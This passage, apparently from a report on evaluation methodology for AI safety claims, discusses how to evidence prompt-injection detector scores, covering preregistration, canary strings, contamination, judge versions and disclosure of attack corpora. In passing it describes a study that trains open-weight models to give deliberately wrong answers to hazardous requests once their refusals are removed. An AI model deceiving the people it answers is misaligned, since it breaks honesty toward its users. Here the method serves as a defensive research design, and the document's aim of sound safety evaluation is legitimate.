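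### Grading the evidence

The table gives the strongest wording that each level of evidence supports, using the invented group's original story as the example. The wording in each row applies only if the checks succeed.

For the order of events, Antares-Smaug belongs in the first row because no outside source confirms when its hashes were made. Bronder's main run belongs in the third. After the audit, the invented group's 85% drops to the second row, and the paper can no longer call it a held-out result.

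| Evidence | Strongest wording it permits | What still depends on the authors' word |
|---|---|---|
| Author's statement only | "The authors report that their detector caught 255 of 300 attacks that they had held out." | Everything |
| Published files with matching hashes | "The published detector catches 255 of the 300 published test attacks." | The order of events and the number of openings |
| Clean evaluation logs that name the code version | "The authors' logs record one test run, in which this version of the detector caught 255 of 300 attacks." | The dates, and whether the logs are complete and unedited |
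| External timestamps for the corpus and the detector, as well as clean logs | "The corpus existed by 3 March and the detector by 10 April. The authors report one test run, on 12 April, which caught 255 of 300 attacks." | Whether defence work began before 3 March, and whether anyone opened the test early |
| Test attacks generated after a timestamped freeze, from a public random value | "The detector was final before these 300 attacks existed, and it caught 255 of them." | Whether the builders practised on the same generator, and whether they report every test they made |
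| Outside custodian and external timestamps | "An independent custodian ran the frozen detector once on 300 attacks that its builders had not received, and it caught 255." | Whether the builders had seen the attacks elsewhere; for the rest, readers rely on the custodian |

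## What do these practices leave unproved, and are they worth requiring?

The best-supported result comes from a custodian who tests a frozen defence once on attacks its builders never received. Even that result covers only one defence, one corpus and one scoring method. It can still be misleading in several ways, and the three practices protect against some of them much better than others.

### Trials that leave no record

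A group can keep a perfect record of one project and never mention five others that it abandoned. Published results can also mislead when nobody hides anything. Suppose 20 groups each run one well-guarded test, using 300 attacks, on a detector that really catches 80% of attacks. The chance that at least one group scores 85% or more is about one in four. If only that group publishes, readers will see a clean record and an inflated score.

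*Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that researchers publish 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48% of those with negative ones. At those rates, if half of all trials had positive results, about two thirds of the published trials would be positive.

The best response is to register every study publicly before it has results, so that others can see if it was abandoned. But a group could register a study after finishing it, which Carro, Burnell and colleagues call "post-registration" in *PREP-Eval*. They suggest that outsiders comment on the plan before the evaluation begins, because someone who has already collected the data can't easily adopt a reviewer's changes. This safeguard probably works less well for AI evaluations than for experiments on people, since a group can often make the changes and rerun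 everything in an afternoon.

### What the builders already know

Restricting access to the test files doesn't stop builders who wrote the test attacks from remembering them. A group that can't get outsiders to write the attacks can at least estimate how much this knowledge helps by building a second defence that openly uses it, as Khan and P did with their informed sanitiser. A small difference in performance between the two defences would be only weak reassurance, because the builders of the first may have used what they knew without noticing.

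Test results can also influence development through aggregate scores. In the preprint *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trains open-weight models to give wrong answers to hazardous requests after someone has removed their refusals. Russinovich scored the frozen test prompts once, after choosing the final version of each model. But those prompts had counted towards overall pass marks during development, although nobody had looked at the individual results.

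Russinovich instead tested two models on 100 untouched prompts. A judge found a fatal flaw in 63% and 79% of the answers, compared with 73% and 86% on the prompts used to choose the versions. Both rates were lower, as expected, but the samples are too small to show how much of the drop comes from that choice.

### Test attacks in a model's training data

Many detectors are built on a language model whose training data may include the test attacks. Tagging a corpus early can make this more likely, because attacks published in March can end up in the training data of a model trained in June.

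Benchmark authors try to keep their data out of model training by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file, along with a request not to train on any document containing it. A company can then search its training data for the string and remove those files. An outsider can also give a model the first part of the string and ask for the rest. A model that completes it correctly has almost certainly seen the string, because it is too long and random to guess.

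The canary string protects a benchmark only if companies search for it, and it fails when someone copies an attack into a forum post without the string. If a model completes the string correctly, the string was in its training data, but the attacks may not have been, since the string may also appear in discussions of the benchmark. A failed completion proves even less, because models don't memorise all their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, carried a canary string, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of it had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of its results.

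Outsiders can rarely check for overlap. No major developer adequately reports overlap, according to a 2025 index of company transparency cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, an Oxford preprint by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026).

A group can avoid the problem by building its detector on a model released before anyone wrote the attacks. It can also keep the attacks private until after the test, publishing only a salted hash beforehand. Neither method helps with attacks that have been online for years. Registering a plan for the next model, as Thomas and colleagues propose, prevents tuning to that model but makes this problem worse, because a public test has had more time to enter a newer model's training data.

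### A judge that changes after the freeze

Many evaluations use a language model to judge whether a response is harmful. If the company that runs this judge updates it after the freeze, the same responses can get different scores. The plan should therefore name a dated version of the judge, and the group should save every response so that others can score them again. An open-weight judge is safer, because the group can publish a hash of the weights and the company can't withdraw them.

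A fixed judge can still be wrong. Russinovich used one dated version of GPT-4.1 and checked parts of its work with a second model and with people. In one analysis, a reference run had to succeed on at least half of its prompts for the method to count as valid. The run passed under automated scoring, but people who scored it blind found success rates of 29% and 38% on two sets of outputs. Russinovich therefore labelled that analysis exploratory.

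Small differences in ordinary scoring software can also change scores. Gringras (2026), in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes an exercise from late 2024 in which government institutes in the US, UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted answers and how long it allowed the model's replies to be. A frozen plan should include both settings.

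### A sound score on the wrong test

Freezing a test does not ensure that it measures what its authors say it measures. Gringras gave models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. The first three rows of the table show the share of safe answers, and the last two show accuracy on control tests.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
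| Social bias (BBQ) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| Resisting pressure to agree with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The control scores did not also rise, which suggests that open-ended scoring is not simply more lenient. A group could freeze either version of the bias test, guard it perfectly and report 83% or 99% for the same models, depending on the version.

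Corpora that appear to test the same thing can also contain different kinds of request. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a preprint, reviews 13 public collections of requests for malicious code, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and concludes that their refusal rates measure different things. Some mix requests for working programs with requests for information. In an unpublished test by Young and Moody, 13 coding models refused nearly all the requests for information but complied far more often with matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, so the mix of prompts could largely determine a model's score.

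The best reply is to include a validity check in the frozen plan, such as asking a sample of the questions in both formats. Publishing the raw responses also helps, because other researchers can then find faults the authors missed.

A fixed test set, however well guarded, does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Does committing early change what people report?

Psychology has the best evidence, and it suggests that the type of commitment matters a great deal. In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect any data. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that if the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees publication whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. They can make only minor changes after that, with the editor's approval.

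*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

Plain preregistration, in which researchers file a plan but no journal promises to publish the results, looks much weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (median 216 versus 116) and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of the sample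 size they needed.

That comparison has its own weakness. For preregistered studies, the researchers counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan, but for the others they counted nearly every result in the results section, including many minor ones. This may explain why their figure for ordinary papers is so far below 96%, and it could have hidden a real difference.

Authors also often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed their plans without deviation, and only one of the other 25 disclosed all its deviations.

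The medical evidence is harder to interpret. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so without a declared main outcome, researchers might have presented them as successes.

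Registration may not be the whole explanation, since newer drugs may have had less left to improve. Tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed. But 18 of the 25 later trials had started before the US trial registry opened in 2000, so researchers could not have registered them when they began.

This evidence may transfer only partly to AI safety. The temptations are similar, since researchers doing all three kinds of study can choose among analyses and would like a good result. But AI evaluations are much easier to repeat in private, so a filed plan probably proves less than it does for a trial that took five years. These studies also measured how often results were positive, which gives little indication of how many points early commitment would take off a detector's score. No similar comparison of AI safety papers seems to exist.

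Single cases do show that preregistered AI safety studies can report failed predictions. Gringras's study tested agent scaffolding, the software that wraps a model and may split up its tasks or ask it to review its answers. It covered six models, four set-ups and four safety benchmarks, with 62,808 scored observations. Three of its five directional predictions failed:

- Gringras expected a set-up with several cooperating agents to refuse more harmless requests, but it refused fewer.
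- TruthfulQA was meant to be a control that scaffolding wouldn't affect. Under a scaffold that splits each task among separate model calls, its score fell by 19.5 points.
- The effect was expected to grow smoothly as scaffolds became more complex, but it appeared as a single step.

Gringras also did not predict the main cause. The task-splitting scaffold usually dropped the list of possible answers, which turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Gringras found this while exploring the data and then preregistered a separate experiment with 18 checks that could have disproved it. Fifteen passed fully, three passed in part and none failed.

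The plan did not protect the study from every error. A fault in the program that extracted answers produced a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark, and Gringras found it only by reading raw responses. Gringras had also built the software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested and the one with the highest safety scores, though the conclusions held when that model was excluded.

### What the practices cost

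Planning takes time at the start of a project, but Carro and colleagues argue that it saves time later, for instance by revealing before an expensive run that the test has too few examples. They accept that their protocol is a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests. A company that urgently needs to block a new jailbreak shouldn't wait for a registration, but it shouldn't claim afterwards that the patch generalises. Van den Akker and colleagues found no sign that preregistration slows publication. Journals took an average of 258 days to accept preregistered studies and 269 days to accept the others.

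A freeze also preserves mistakes, but authors can correct them if they show both versions. After registering their plan, van den Akker and colleagues realised that one of its comparisons was unfair because it included predictions of no effect on only one side. They removed those predictions, disclosed the change and also reported the planned analysis, which led to the same conclusion.

The hardest drawback to avoid is that publishing working attacks may help people who want to use them, but an outsider needs the attacks to check a claim about them. None of the 13 collections that Young and Moody reviewed has access restrictions, a process for vetting people who request the data, or a documented policy for taking material down.

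Under controlled disclosure, a few approved reviewers examine the corpus in confidence, and the public gets a summary of the methods, the result and the reviewers' verdict. If the authors publish a salted hash of the corpus before the test and give the reviewers the salt, the reviewers can confirm that they received the corpus the authors froze.

### Two proposals

Carro and colleagues designed PREP-Eval for AI evaluations in general. They come from universities, the Alan Turing Institute and the European Commission's AI Office, and write in a personal capacity. The protocol has six phases:

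1. Set the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the tests and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and preregister it.
4. Run pilots, document any changes and collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis, then any further checks.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every deviation and file the final report with the original plan.

The registration can be private, which suits a company or a sensitive test. The protocol also suggests naming in advance which tests will track progress and which are for the finished model. This resembles a development and test split, but the main steps don't include locking the test data. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol by applying it to five existing studies and a hypothetical one. This shows that people can fill it in, but not that it makes evaluations more reliable.

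Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, that papers on the safety of the most capable models list every safety claim, state exactly what was tested and assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, with enough material to rerun the test | An ordinary empirical result |
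| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified result |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, and never that a model is safe enough to release |

Authors who can't show their evidence to anyone can still mention a result, but must weaken the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with five questions on the existing author checklist, test a confidential panel on at most five papers in the second year, and add public labels and penalties in the third.

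They answer five objections:

- *Dangerous material must stay secret.* Confidential review doesn't require publication, and medical ethics boards already work this way.
- *Companies don't need a conference's approval.* They still submit important work because peer review gives it credibility, and the rule would cover only those papers.
- *Strict rules would drive companies away.* Companies already combine public reports with private access for outside reviewers, and a refusal to allow even that tells readers something about the claim.
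- *A test can't reproduce real use.* Authors would have to state the differences, and a claim about real use based on an offline test would carry that limit.
- *Reviewers could leak material or favour companies.* Panel members would be independent, serve three-year terms, step aside if they had worked with the authors in the past five years, and leave a log of what they opened.

The first answer is convincing, but the second and third are weaker because companies can make their most important safety claims without a conference. The preprint's example, the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, relied on Anthropic's reports and evaluations by outside institutes.

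The proposal's public tier also covers prompts, code, scoring rules and model versions, but not when researchers fixed the prompts or how often they tested on them. Both details matter for claims about unseen attacks. The invented group could meet the proposal's standard whichever of the three histories lay behind its 85%. A paper on a small injection filter also might not count as making a frontier safety claim.

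### Does anyone require these records?

These practices apparently aren't required yet. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues described reproducibility for frontier safety claims as "currently optional, fragmented, and unstandardised". They note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation protocols. That is much less specific than requiring a frozen test split or an access record. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its own evaluations while maintaining their quality, but this internal practice doesn't bind other researchers.

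A requirement would work only if somebody checked compliance. Leading medical journals have required trials to be registered in advance since 2005, but *Registration of published randomized trials* found that 622 of 938 trials (66%) that began enrolling patients after that year were registered at all.

The records that take the least work are worth requiring for any claim that a defence detects unseen attacks: timestamped hashes of the corpus and the defence, a list of every time the test split was opened, and a list of deviations from the plan. A group that keeps them as it works needs perhaps a few hours in total. Conferences could still accept papers without these records but require the score to be called a development result. Demanding an outside custodian for every student project would be excessive, but it would be reasonable when a company uses the score to justify releasing a model.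 With or without a custodian, a reviewer should compare the plan with the paper, because the undisclosed deviations in psychology were in studies whose plans anyone could have read.
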